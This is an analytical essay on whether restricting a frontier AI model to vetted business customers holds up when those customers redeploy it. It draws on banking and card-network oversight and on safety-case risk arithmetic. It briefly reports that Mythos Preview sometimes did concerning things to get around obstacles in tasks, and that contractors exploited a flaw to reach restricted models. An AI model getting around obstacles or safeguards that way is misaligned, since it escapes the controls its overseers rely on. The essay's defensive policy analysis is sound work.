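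Both laws make an exception if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A laboratory that tests a model before release would qualify. A member of Project Glasswing that used Mythos to look for flaws in its own software probably would not, because it was using the model for its own work. OpenAI's June preview of GPT-5.6 Sol for about 20 partners is a harder case, since some partners may have been testing the model and others using it for their own work.

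When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which would presumably include a general ban on redeployment. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither law requires the developer to estimate how many people will use the model through its customers' products.

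In the laws, "internal use" also means use inside the developer, while the internal-use restrictions in developers' contracts refer to use inside the customer. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use. If a bank lets only its own staff use a model, the bank would call that internal, but the developer has deployed the model to the bank.

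The bank has no duties as a frontier developer in either case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's definition leaves out companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models. That excludes the builder, the tutor, and Amazon when it hosts Claude. California also defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model, so the result there should be the same.

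Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. In California, the deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe it has. The definition is narrow, covering incidents such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or certain catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The student's scam emails would not qualify. If a qualifying incident happens in a customer's app, neither law requires the customer to tell the developer, though members of the public can report it to the state themselves.

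Both states' bans on misleading statements may matter more for enterprise-only access. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer said that selling only to businesses kept a dangerous model away from the public, but knew that a customer's free app offered the same model to millions. The statement could be misleading even if the developer had no consumer accounts. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

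California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### The American plan to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) argued that foreign hackers rent American servers, abandon them after an attack and quickly rent others. Hackers could also rent through foreign resellers that might not record their customers' identities, which made the hackers harder for the police to trace.

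The proposal covered resellers by making the American company responsible for their checks. It defined a foreign reseller as any foreign person with an account at an American cloud company who provides some or all of that company's services to someone else. Each reseller would have to verify its own foreign customers and report any that used the servers to train a large AI model with potential for cyberattacks. The American company would pass the report to the government. According to *BIS proposes KYC and other cybersecurity requirements on cloud services*, the checks would extend to a customer's real owners. The sign-up forms described earlier often do not include a question about ownership.

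Cloud companies and others had commented on an earlier outline of the plan. They said providers collected no standard set of information from new customers, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. Some thought the rule would fail because skilled attackers know how to get around identity checks.

The proposal has not become law. In early 2026, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) showed no matching final rule. The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. Its duties for resellers come mainly from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which a March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists as revoked. Its checks on direct customers rest on a 2021 executive order, which the notice still lists among the measures against foreign cyberattacks. The 2021 order also mentions people who sublet cloud services, so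 the department might try to rebuild some of the reseller duties on that.

Even a final rule would do little to identify the student, who only sends prompts to a model that someone else runs. The proposal covered people who rent servers to run their own software, and its AI reports were about training. Ansari found the same gap in the European and American rules based on training thresholds, none of which imposes duties tied to how a model is later used.

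Export rules now depend partly on who the direct customer serves. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a lot of computing power to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Previously, export controls did not stop data centres from offering such companies remote access to the chips, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

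A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) also requires the buyer to check its own customers, so that unauthorised people cannot use the chips remotely. A data centre can follow both rules more easily than Anthropic could follow the June directive, because it can look up where a large customer has its headquarters but could hardly check every person who sends a prompt.

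### Moving money for another bank's customers

In correspondent banking, one bank provides services to another. A Kenyan bank without an American branch might keep an account at a bank in New York and use it to send dollars for its customers. The New York bank is the correspondent and the Kenyan bank the respondent. The Kenyan bank's customers have no contract with the New York bank, just as the student has none with Anthropic.

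The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, sets the international standard. CFATF's *FATF Recommendation 13* requires the New York bank to understand the Kenyan bank's business, reputation and supervision, and to assess its controls against money laundering. Senior managers must approve the relationship, and both banks must know which of them is responsible for what.

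The New York bank does not have to check each of the Kenyan bank's customers, as FATF (2016) confirmed in guidance on these relationships. The New York bank relies on the Kenyan bank to do that, but it should monitor the payments that pass through the account and ask about any that look unusual. FATF issued the guidance partly because banks were cutting off whole groups of customers to avoid risk. It warned that this shuts people out of the financial system and makes their money harder to trace.

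The standard is higher for a payable-through account, which the respondent's customers can use directly, for example by writing cheques on it. The correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has checked those customers and can provide the results on request. These customers are like people who can write their own prompts in an app, since both give instructions directly. A security firm's clients who only receive finished reports are closer to the customers of an ordinary correspondent account.

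US rules also cover nested accounts, where the Kenyan bank lets a third bank send payments through its New York account. If a foreign bank belongs to certain high-risk groups, such as banks with an offshore licence, the American bank must find out whether it serves other foreign banks in this way. If it does, the American bank must take reasonable steps to assess and reduce the risk, which may include learning the other banks' names. The American bank must also find out who can direct payments through any payable-through account. It can decide how much to ask less risky banks.

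American banks may not hold accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere, and must take reasonable steps to stop shell banks from using the accounts they hold for other foreign banks. They must also have procedures for refusing or closing a foreign bank's account when they can't complete their checks on that bank.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, considers the risk generally higher when a respondent uses the account to serve its own customers than when it uses the account only for itself. AI developers could make the same distinction between redeployment and internal use, but their ordinary terms usually allow both without further checks.

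### The $160 billion that passed through Estonia

The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, shows how this system can fail. Between 2008 and 2016, the branch ran a profitable business serving customers from outside Estonia, including many from Russia. According to the US Department of Justice, the branch moved about $160 billion through American banks for these customers. Some of the customers used shell companies that hid who owned the money.

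The American banks asked about the branch's customers and controls, but Danske misled them about both. In December 2022, Danske pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion, about 1.3% of the money that had passed through. In 2020, New York's financial regulator also fined a correspondent bank, Deutsche Bank, $150 million for failures in three relationships, one of them with Danske's Estonian branch.

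The American banks relied on answers from Danske, which profited from the business they were asking about. An AI developer that relies on a customer's declaration has the same weakness. The banks were better placed than a developer would be, because Danske was a large, supervised bank with a legal duty to know its customers, and the payments came with names and amounts. Suspect money still went through for years, and although the later penalties may deter other banks, they could not reverse those payments.

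### How card networks handle small merchants

A shop that accepts cards normally needs an agreement with an acquirer, a bank that collects card payments for merchants. Signing up every market stall would be slow and expensive, so acquirers work with payment facilitators such as Square. The facilitator signs up the merchants and passes their payments to the acquirer. It is in much the same position as the chatbot builder, which lets tutors use Claude without their own agreement with Anthropic.

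Visa and Mastercard require the acquirer to register each facilitator and answer for the conduct of the facilitator and its merchants. The facilitator must sign an agreement with each merchant, check that the merchant is a genuine business and monitor its payments. Acquirers also share a list of merchants they have dropped, so a dishonest merchant can't simply switch to another facilitator. AI developers are not known to check any comparable shared list of banned customers.

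Everyone in the chain has a financial reason to do these checks. If a merchant takes payment for 1,000 concert tickets and disappears, the cardholders can get their money back. The facilitator has to cover the loss, usually within months, and the acquirer pays if the facilitator can't. A victim of the student's scam has no such way to recover money from the builder or Anthropic and would have to sue.

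Large merchants need a direct agreement with the acquirer. For many years, each network's rules set the threshold at $1 million a year in sales on its cards, though the networks revise such figures and allow exceptions. A café with sales of $50,000 a month on one network's cards could stay with the facilitator, but a chain with $100,000 a month would have to sign with the acquirer.

Mastercard also forbids one facilitator from working through another, so there can be only one intermediary between the acquirer and the merchant. Anthropic's ordinary terms contain no such limit, so a tutor on the builder's platform could let other tutors create chatbots. xAI comes closer to the card networks by requiring its permission for a platform whose customers run platforms of their own.

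### Would the same method work for prompts?

Correspondent banks and card networks use a similar method. They assess the intermediary instead of each of its customers, and ask whether it serves other intermediaries. They demand more information as volume or risk grows, and make the intermediary pay for failures. The table applies this method to the chatbot builder.

| Step | In finance | For the chatbot builder | Main difficulty |
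|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the intermediary | Examine its checks on customers | Ask how it finds and removes abusive tutors and students, then test this | Many builders have no legal duty to identify users |
| Disclose further layers | Ask about nested banks; forbid chains of facilitators | List tutors who let others build chatbots | The builder may not know |
| Ask for more as risk grows | Sign large merchants directly | Require details of the largest or riskiest chatbots | Volume is a poor measure of harm |
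| Penalise the intermediary | Fines and refunds | Suspension or payment for losses | Suspension also cuts off honest users |

Banks and AI developers differ most, in practice, in the data they receive. Banks attach standard information to each payment. For transfers of $3,000 or more, US rules require the sender's bank to pass on the sender's name, address and account number, and the amount. The next bank can compare the name with a sanctions list and the amount with what it expects from that account. A prompt comes with the builder's account key, perhaps an end-user identifier, and text of any length on any subject. Developers have no agreed fields for who is asking, where they are or how many companies the request has passed through.

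But the text of a prompt often reveals more about the person's purpose than a payment does. A $500 transfer looks the same whether it pays for rent or stolen goods, while a request for a convincing fake bank message is suspicious whoever sends it. Identity matters more in areas like cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender could send the same request, so the banks' method would help most there.

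Developers could also agree on a few standard labels for builders to attach to each request, giving the type of product, whether the user is outside the organisation, and a code for the business that runs the chatbot. Card payments already carry a code for the merchant's type of business. These labels would help a developer notice that a chatbot registered for essay help was answering hundreds of questions about malware. A dishonest builder could mislabel its requests, but it would then have to keep the labels consistent with the text of the requests.

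A volume threshold would need more adjustment. In card payments, a merchant's sales give a fair idea of how much money cardholders could lose. The amount of text a model processes is a much worse guide to harm. A coding agent can go through more text in an hour than a class of students does in a term, and one short answer about a weapon could do more damage than either. The number of end users and the capabilities they can access would be better measures.

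Suppose the builder hosts 10,000 chatbots and the 100 largest have 80% of the users. If Anthropic asked for the names and purposes of only those 100, it would know which businesses served most of the builder's users. It would probably miss a scammer, who needs only one small chatbot. Random tests of the other 9,900, or extra checks on those that raise the most alarms, would catch some of the scammers. These numbers are invented, but a few products probably account for most users on many platforms.

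Stricter checks could also lead a developer to refuse to serve chatbot builders at all rather than answer for every tutor, an effect FATF warned about in banking. The tutors could then move to an open-weight model, which no developer can monitor or withdraw. Ansari also notes that monitoring each request intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

The method works in finance partly because banks have little choice. Regulators can fine a correspondent bank that fails to act properly on the risks a respondent bank poses, as they fined Deutsche Bank, and all its competitors face similar rules. An AI developer that questions its customers more closely risks losing them to one that does not. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to putting similar pressure on developers, because it requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks from the use of their models.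 But it does not specify what a developer must ask a customer that serves others.

Disclosure of further layers would be the easiest part to adopt, because it requires no new data in the prompt and Anthropic already has a contractual right to ask customers about their use of its services. The builder could report every few months how many of its tutors serve outsiders and whether any of them let others build chatbots. Anthropic would then know how many businesses stood between it and the student, though still not the student's name.

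## How much can the restriction support in a safety case?

Even if the chatbot builder reported every layer beneath it, Anthropic would still have to decide what its restriction on customers proves. A developer that offers a model only to approved organisations may be making any of three claims. The credentials claim is that only approved organisations hold the keys and accounts that give access to the model. The rules claim is that the developer's use rules bind every end user. The population claim is that nobody outside a defined group of people can obtain the model's dangerous capability. Only the population claim, if true, would limit who could do harm with the model, but what developers learn when they approve customers mostly supports the credentials claim.

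### Credentials, rules and population

People who write safety cases look for defeaters, which are anything that would invalidate a step of the argument if true. The table lists the main defeaters for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main defeaters | Can it survive permitted redeployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Approval records, login logs, searches for leaked keys | Theft, resale, false applications | Yes |
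| Rules | The terms each customer shows its users, and proof that users accepted them | One company in the chain leaves the rules out, or users get no notice of them | Only if every company passes the rules on |
| Population | Checks on who can use each product, and tests in which outsiders try to get in | A public app, shared accounts, dangerous answers passed to outsiders | Only if customers admit nobody outside the group, or safeguards block the capability |

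Suppose a developer's only customer is a bank that it has vetted thoroughly. The bank keeps its key on its own servers and never shares it, but launches a free app in which anyone can ask the model anything. The credentials claim is still true, but the population claim is false, because people can use the model through the app without holding the key.

To establish who uses the model, rather than just who holds credentials, the developer would also have to show that customers keep outsiders from steering the model or receiving dangerous answers from it, and that everyone with access at each customer belongs to the defined group. An internal-use restriction helps with the first requirement if customers obey it, but ordinary commercial terms do not.

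The rules claim does not fill this gap. The claim is hard to establish, because a restriction passed on in 90% of handovers would reach only about 73% of the students at the end of chains like the tutor's. Even if every student had accepted Anthropic's rules, one who wanted to send scam emails could break them. The rules mainly give someone in the chain grounds to close the student's account afterwards.

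The population claim also depends on how the developer defines the group. "Security staff at approved organisations" is a real limit because an employer can check who belongs, whereas anyone can join "users of our customers' products" by downloading an app.

A developer can also establish the population claim without restricting its customers, if its safeguards stop everyone from using the dangerous capability, regardless of who has access to the model. Anthropic described Fable and Mythos in its June system card as two forms of one model, but the argument that Fable is safe to release depends on its safeguards, while the argument for Mythos depends on restricted access. Redeployment is therefore a fairly small concern for Fable if its safeguards work, but it would undermine the main reason for thinking Mythos safe to release.

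### What developers claim for their access limits

Anthropic has described its vetting mostly in terms of organisations. In 2025, it said that it let some users work with models whose answers its classifiers did not restrict. It vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, complied with Anthropic's policies and protected information well. It also hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials. This is useful evidence for the credentials claim, but it is little evidence about the people an organisation might go on to serve.

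Anthropic (2026) wrote in its September system card for the next version that "direct access to Mythos 5.1" was limited to vetted individuals and organisations. The word "direct" allows for clients who benefit from a partner's work. The sentence would be true even if a partner put Mythos inside a product with a million users, although the rules of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme forbid this without separate approval.

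Another reason Anthropic limited Mythos in April was to give defenders more time to harden their systems, according to *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026). Axios reported that Anthropic had made broader access conditional on building sufficient safeguards. On this argument, the restriction only has to hold until the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic's April risk report on Mythos Preview, the version it first gave to partners, examined a different danger, that the model might take harmful actions on its own. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes did concerning things to get around obstacles in a task. Vetting users does little about this, because the model could do such things while working for an honest customer. More users would give it more opportunities to do them.

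OpenAI gives vetted access a limited role. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the company "cannot rely on any single category of safeguards", and gives vetted access as an example. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's policy of November 18, 2026, sets out how the categories fit together. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from other systems, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. A model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release to outsiders.

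According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI expects the number and variety of users to rise sharply at release, and expects some of them to try to make the model cause harm. So at that stage it relies on the model's training, on classifiers, and on investigations that can combine evidence from several accounts. It treats Daybreak and Rosalind, its restricted programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, as an additional layer that makes the model harder for attackers to use. OpenAI's general argument therefore assumes that the model will have many users, some of them hostile, which is safer than assuming that approved customers will keep hostile users out.

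None of this is a published safety case for enterprise-only access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", and its guidelines concern training runs. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. It does not specify how much of that reduction may come from choosing customers.

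Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to do serious harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the skill and argues that its safeguards prevent misuse. An access limit can support only a control case, because it doesn't change what the model is able to do.

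The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, recommends access limits mainly for versions with relaxed safeguards. It also describes staged release, in which a developer might start with verified commercial customers, move on to researchers and finally open the model to the public. This order makes sense only if the commercial customers can't redeploy the model. Otherwise, the public could get access in the first stage, before the developer has learned anything from the later ones.

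Outsiders can seldom tell how much a developer relies on any of these limits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. The scores measure what companies committed to on paper, which may differ from what they do.

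### 50,000 people whom somebody else vetted

Anthropic has also given many outside contractors access to its models and left the vetting to the vendors that employed them. The contractors worked on its human feedback platforms, where people talk to the models or rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Many of the vendors had no screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", one of Anthropic's categories for people who seek chemical or biological weapons.

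From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms. When Anthropic found the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search what the contractors had typed. Sonnet flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

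Anthropic found no misuse by the 50,000 poorly vetted contractors who had unfiltered access. This supports some optimism about end users whom only a customer has checked. The support is weak because the search would have missed any misuse that Sonnet did not recognise, and because the contractors were there to do paid work. People choose a public app for their own purposes, and some would choose it for a capability they could not get elsewhere.

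Anthropic's February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so it left out thousands of people who were already using the models. Any developer could make the same mistake about a customer's new product. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and it sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

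### Where users enter a calculation of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn tests of its safeguards into an estimate of risk. In its hypothetical example, a developer sells an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause that harm.

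The developer first pays testers to get dangerous answers out of the protected model, and records how long they take. An attacker would have to spend this extra time too, and some would give up. The developer then estimates the risk with this formula:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts expected in a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance of success after an attacker has spent time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model, and the difference is the risk that the release adds.

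The formula does not include the number of users. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make a fixed number of attempts a year, whether or not the developer releases the model, and that every attacker can use it. A developer that wanted credit for enterprise-only access would have to add a term for the share of attackers who can access the model.

As an invented example, suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year, and each success would cause $1 billion of damage. The average chance of success is 0.1% without the model and 0.3% with it. If every attacker can use the model, its release adds $20 million of expected damage a year (10 × $1 billion × 0.2%). If only 1% of attackers can use it, the added damage falls to $200,000. If one customer then launches an app that half of the attackers can use, it rises to $10 million. This is why the customer with the most open product matters more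 than the average customer.

Redeployment could also raise the number of attempts, because a cheap, convenient product may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and propose choosing values that overstate the risk. A developer with customers in 50 countries would probably have to choose a high value for *a*.

The estimate covers novices, so the testers must be more skilled at getting around the safeguards than a typical novice. If a customer's product also attracts criminal groups with money and experience, the tests could understate the risk even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

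The delay caused by account bans is estimated separately. During the main test, the testers keep their accounts but receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long a banned person takes to get past the identity checks and return. Suppose this takes three days at the developer's own sign-up page. Someone banned five times would lose 15 days, more than doubling the length of a two-week attempt. If they could return through a customer's app in ten minutes with a new email address, five bans would cost them only 50 minutes. A developer that tested only its own sign-up page would greatly overestimate the protection.

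A popular app can increase the risk even if none of its users is malicious. Clymer and colleagues warn that after release, many more people look for ways around the safeguards and share what they find. A curious teenager might post a successful trick online with no bad intentions, and an attacker could then copy it.

The developer in the example keeps testing after release and responds to signs of rising risk within a month. It may improve its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after someone published a trick that defeated all the safeguards, so a month was fast enough. A month would not be fast enough for a harm that needs only a few requests. The choice of users before release matters more for that kind of harm, because the developer may react too late.

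### From 2.5 million users to 102 million

Another invented example shows how redeployment can increase the number of end users. A developer has 500 enterprise customers, each with 5,000 staff who all use the model internally, so it has 2.5 million end users. If one customer instead uses the model in a public product with two million users, the total rises to about 4.5 million. If 50 customers each do so, it rises to about 102 million.

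Suppose also that one end user in 100,000 intends serious misuse, that customers stop half of these people, and that the developer stops 90% of the rest.

| How customers use the model | Approved customers | End users | Malicious users | Malicious users whom nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 internally | 500 | 2.5 million | 25 | About 1 |
| One in a public product | 500 | 4.5 million | 45 | About 2 |
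| Fifty in public products | 500 | 102 million | 1,023 | About 51 |

The number of approved customers stays at 500 throughout, so a developer that tracked only this number would see no change. To bring the figure back down from 51 to about one, its original level, the developer would have to stop 99.8% of the malicious users whom the customers miss, up from 90%.

The result is sensitive to all three assumptions. The next table changes one at a time for the case with 50 public products.

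| Assumption changed | Malicious users whom nobody stops |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| One user in 10,000 is malicious | 511 |
| One user in a million is malicious | 5 |
| Customers stop nobody | 102 |
| Customers stop 90% | 10 |
| The developer stops 50% | 256 |
| The developer stops 99% | 5 |

Malicious users are probably rarer among enterprise users than among the public, because an employer knows its staff, pays them and can dismiss them, while the provider of a free app may have only a user's email address. The public products have 98% of the users in this case, so the result depends almost entirely on the share of public users who are malicious. No developer appears to have published an estimate of that share.

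These are numbers of people, most of whom would probably fail to cause a disaster for lack of skill, money or patience. The developer would also need a limit to compare the number with, and Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

### When both layers miss the same people

To get 51, we multiplied the customers' failure rate by the developer's (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). This is right only if the developer fails as often against the people customers miss as against malicious users in general. It may fail much more often, because those who get past a customer's checks are likely to be more skilled.

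If the developer stops 90% of all 1,023 malicious users, about 102 can still get past its safeguards. If all 102 can also defeat the customers' checks, they all get through, just as they would if the customers checked nothing. But the customers might happen to stop all 102. Success rates of 50% for the customers and 90% for the developer are therefore compatible with any result from zero to 102 people getting through.

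Multiplying becomes more misleading as the customers' checks appear to improve. If customers stop 90% of malicious users, multiplication gives about 10 people who get through, but the worst case is still 102. A developer could therefore report a fivefold improvement even if the checks were no better at stopping the malicious users of most concern.

The customer's safeguards and the developer's are likely to share some failures. A small customer may use the developer's moderation tool as its filter, so wording that gets past one layer will probably get past the other. Both companies may also rely on the same false information. If a customer of Anthropic labels a student's request as essay help, reviewers at both companies may give the student the benefit of the doubt.

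The contractor case shows how one mistake can disable multiple layers of protection inside one company. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore could not use its logs to find what its filter had missed.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test safeguards both individually and in combination. For enterprise access, this means sending test requests through a customer's real product. Suppose testers send 200 harmful requests, and the customer's filter alone would miss 100 while the developer's alone would miss 20. If the two filters fail independently, about 10 requests should get past both. If 20 do, the customer's filter has added nothing, because it stopped none of the requests the developer's filter missed, and the developer should give it no credit in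 the safety case until it improves.

### What the restriction adds even with redeployment

The best argument for giving the restriction partial credit is that an enterprise customer puts obstacles in an attacker's way that would not exist if the developer had released the model to everyone. The travel company can require a login, limit the number of questions and tell the model to discuss only travel. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack would first have to get the booking assistant to answer questions unrelated to travel. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this makes an attack take longer, so it should make some attackers give up.

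How much delay the restriction adds depends on the product. A general chatbot may impose almost no limits beyond those of the underlying model, and makers of free apps usually want sign-up to be as easy as possible. The developer should therefore count only the delay that testers measure in each product, rather than assume the same delay for all products.

A second advantage is that the developer can trace every request to at least an organisation it can contact. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and cyberattacks. Anthropic shared information with the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate. Only one of the misuse cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable was on general sale for only about two of those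 months, Mythos had few users, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

The developer can also withdraw access quickly once it knows of a problem. A few of the contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic ended this within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip. However, the access had been open for several weeks by then, and quick withdrawal is much less useful if detection is slow.

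Finally, a restriction can give defenders time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues note that work on society's defences can make attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging when they do. If defenders used a six-month head start to halve the expected damage, they would halve the risk from every attacker, including those who later got access through somebody's app. The delay protects less if attackers can already get similar capabilities elsewhere, a possibility raised in Nolan's headline, "the real risks may already be out there". A safety case should also stop giving credit for the delay when the restriction ends.

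### Why a developer might deserve less credit

Selling only to businesses can leave a developer knowing less about the people who use its model. The developer could see each person's history and ban individuals in its own app, but it may be unable to tell users apart in a customer's app, and so may miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. For a model with strong safeguards, access through the developer's own app could therefore be safer than access through hundreds of customers.

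A customer can make up for some of this because it may know things about its users that the developer couldn't, such as whether a user has paid for two years or works at a hospital. This helps only if the customer checks that information and acts on it.

Some safety tasks may also go undone because each company expects the other to do them. The developer may expect the customer to screen its users, while the customer expects the model to refuse anything dangerous. When an AI teddy bear talked to testers about sex, OpenAI and the toymaker each already had a rule or promise that should have prevented it. A contract can assign each task to one company, for example by requiring the customer to close accounts within a day of a warning, but the developer then has to check that the customer does so.

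Commercial pressure is probably the hardest objection to answer. The customers with the most end users are also likely to be among those a developer least wants to lose, and suspending one would anger millions of honest people. OpenAI did suspend the toymaker, but it lost little by doing so. Clymer and colleagues rely on restricting access as a last resort, so their argument would fail if the developer were unwilling to suspend a large customer.

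A developer can reduce the pressure by deciding in advance what would lead to a suspension, and by giving the decision to someone who does not answer to the sales team. Few developers had such arrangements when Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

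A fair rule would be to credit each advantage only where it still holds after a customer redeploys the model. Traceability and revocation can still hold, so a developer may count them for any product in which it has shown that they work. It may count delay until the model becomes widely available. It should not count a smaller population of users if a customer's product is open to anyone, however carefully the developer vetted that customer.

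### What would justify more credit

A developer first needs an inventory of the public products its customers build on the model. Each entry would give the product's name, its number of users, the model it runs on, and whether its users can write their own prompts or build further services. In the example with 102 million users, an inventory of only 50 products would cover 98% of those users. It would also show which products the developer should test first.

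End-user identifiers deserve credit in a safety case once the developer has tested them. The developer could open ten accounts on a customer's product and check that it receives ten different identifiers, that each identifier stays the same when the tester logs in again, and that blocking one affects only one tester. It could then measure how long the blocked tester takes to return. Clymer and colleagues already propose this kind of measurement for the developer's own accounts, so the developer would only have to extend the test to its customers' products.

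Audits are necessary because customers' declarations are unreliable, especially when a false one is easy to make. Suppose 450 customers report only internal use. If 23 of them are serving outsiders, a random sample of 60 has a better than 95% chance of including at least one of the 23. If only one customer is serving outsiders, the sample has a 13% chance of including it, and that customer could have two million users. The developer would also have to look for traffic that does not fit the declaration, such as a supposed internal tool that is busiest at weekends.

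Outside auditors could check whether the developer does any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, not yet feasible, where they could rule out serious deception. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at that level would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. They might compare the inventory with billing records, or ask customers directly.

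Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each finding include the conditions under which it is valid, and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A safety case could handle redeployment this way, with "Every customer uses this model internally" as a condition that fails when a customer opens the model to outsiders. In the example, the first public product raises the number of end users by 80%, so the developer should not wait for an annual review to revisit the case.

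The trigger for a new assessment could depend on how dangerous the model is. For a model like Mythos, the developer could require one before any customer launches a product for outsiders. For an ordinary model, it might require one when a product passes 100,000 users, when a customer lets its own users build services, or when an existing product switches to a more capable model. OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from its staff to outside users. A customer's launch deserves a review for the same reason, because it can also open the model to a large new group of people.
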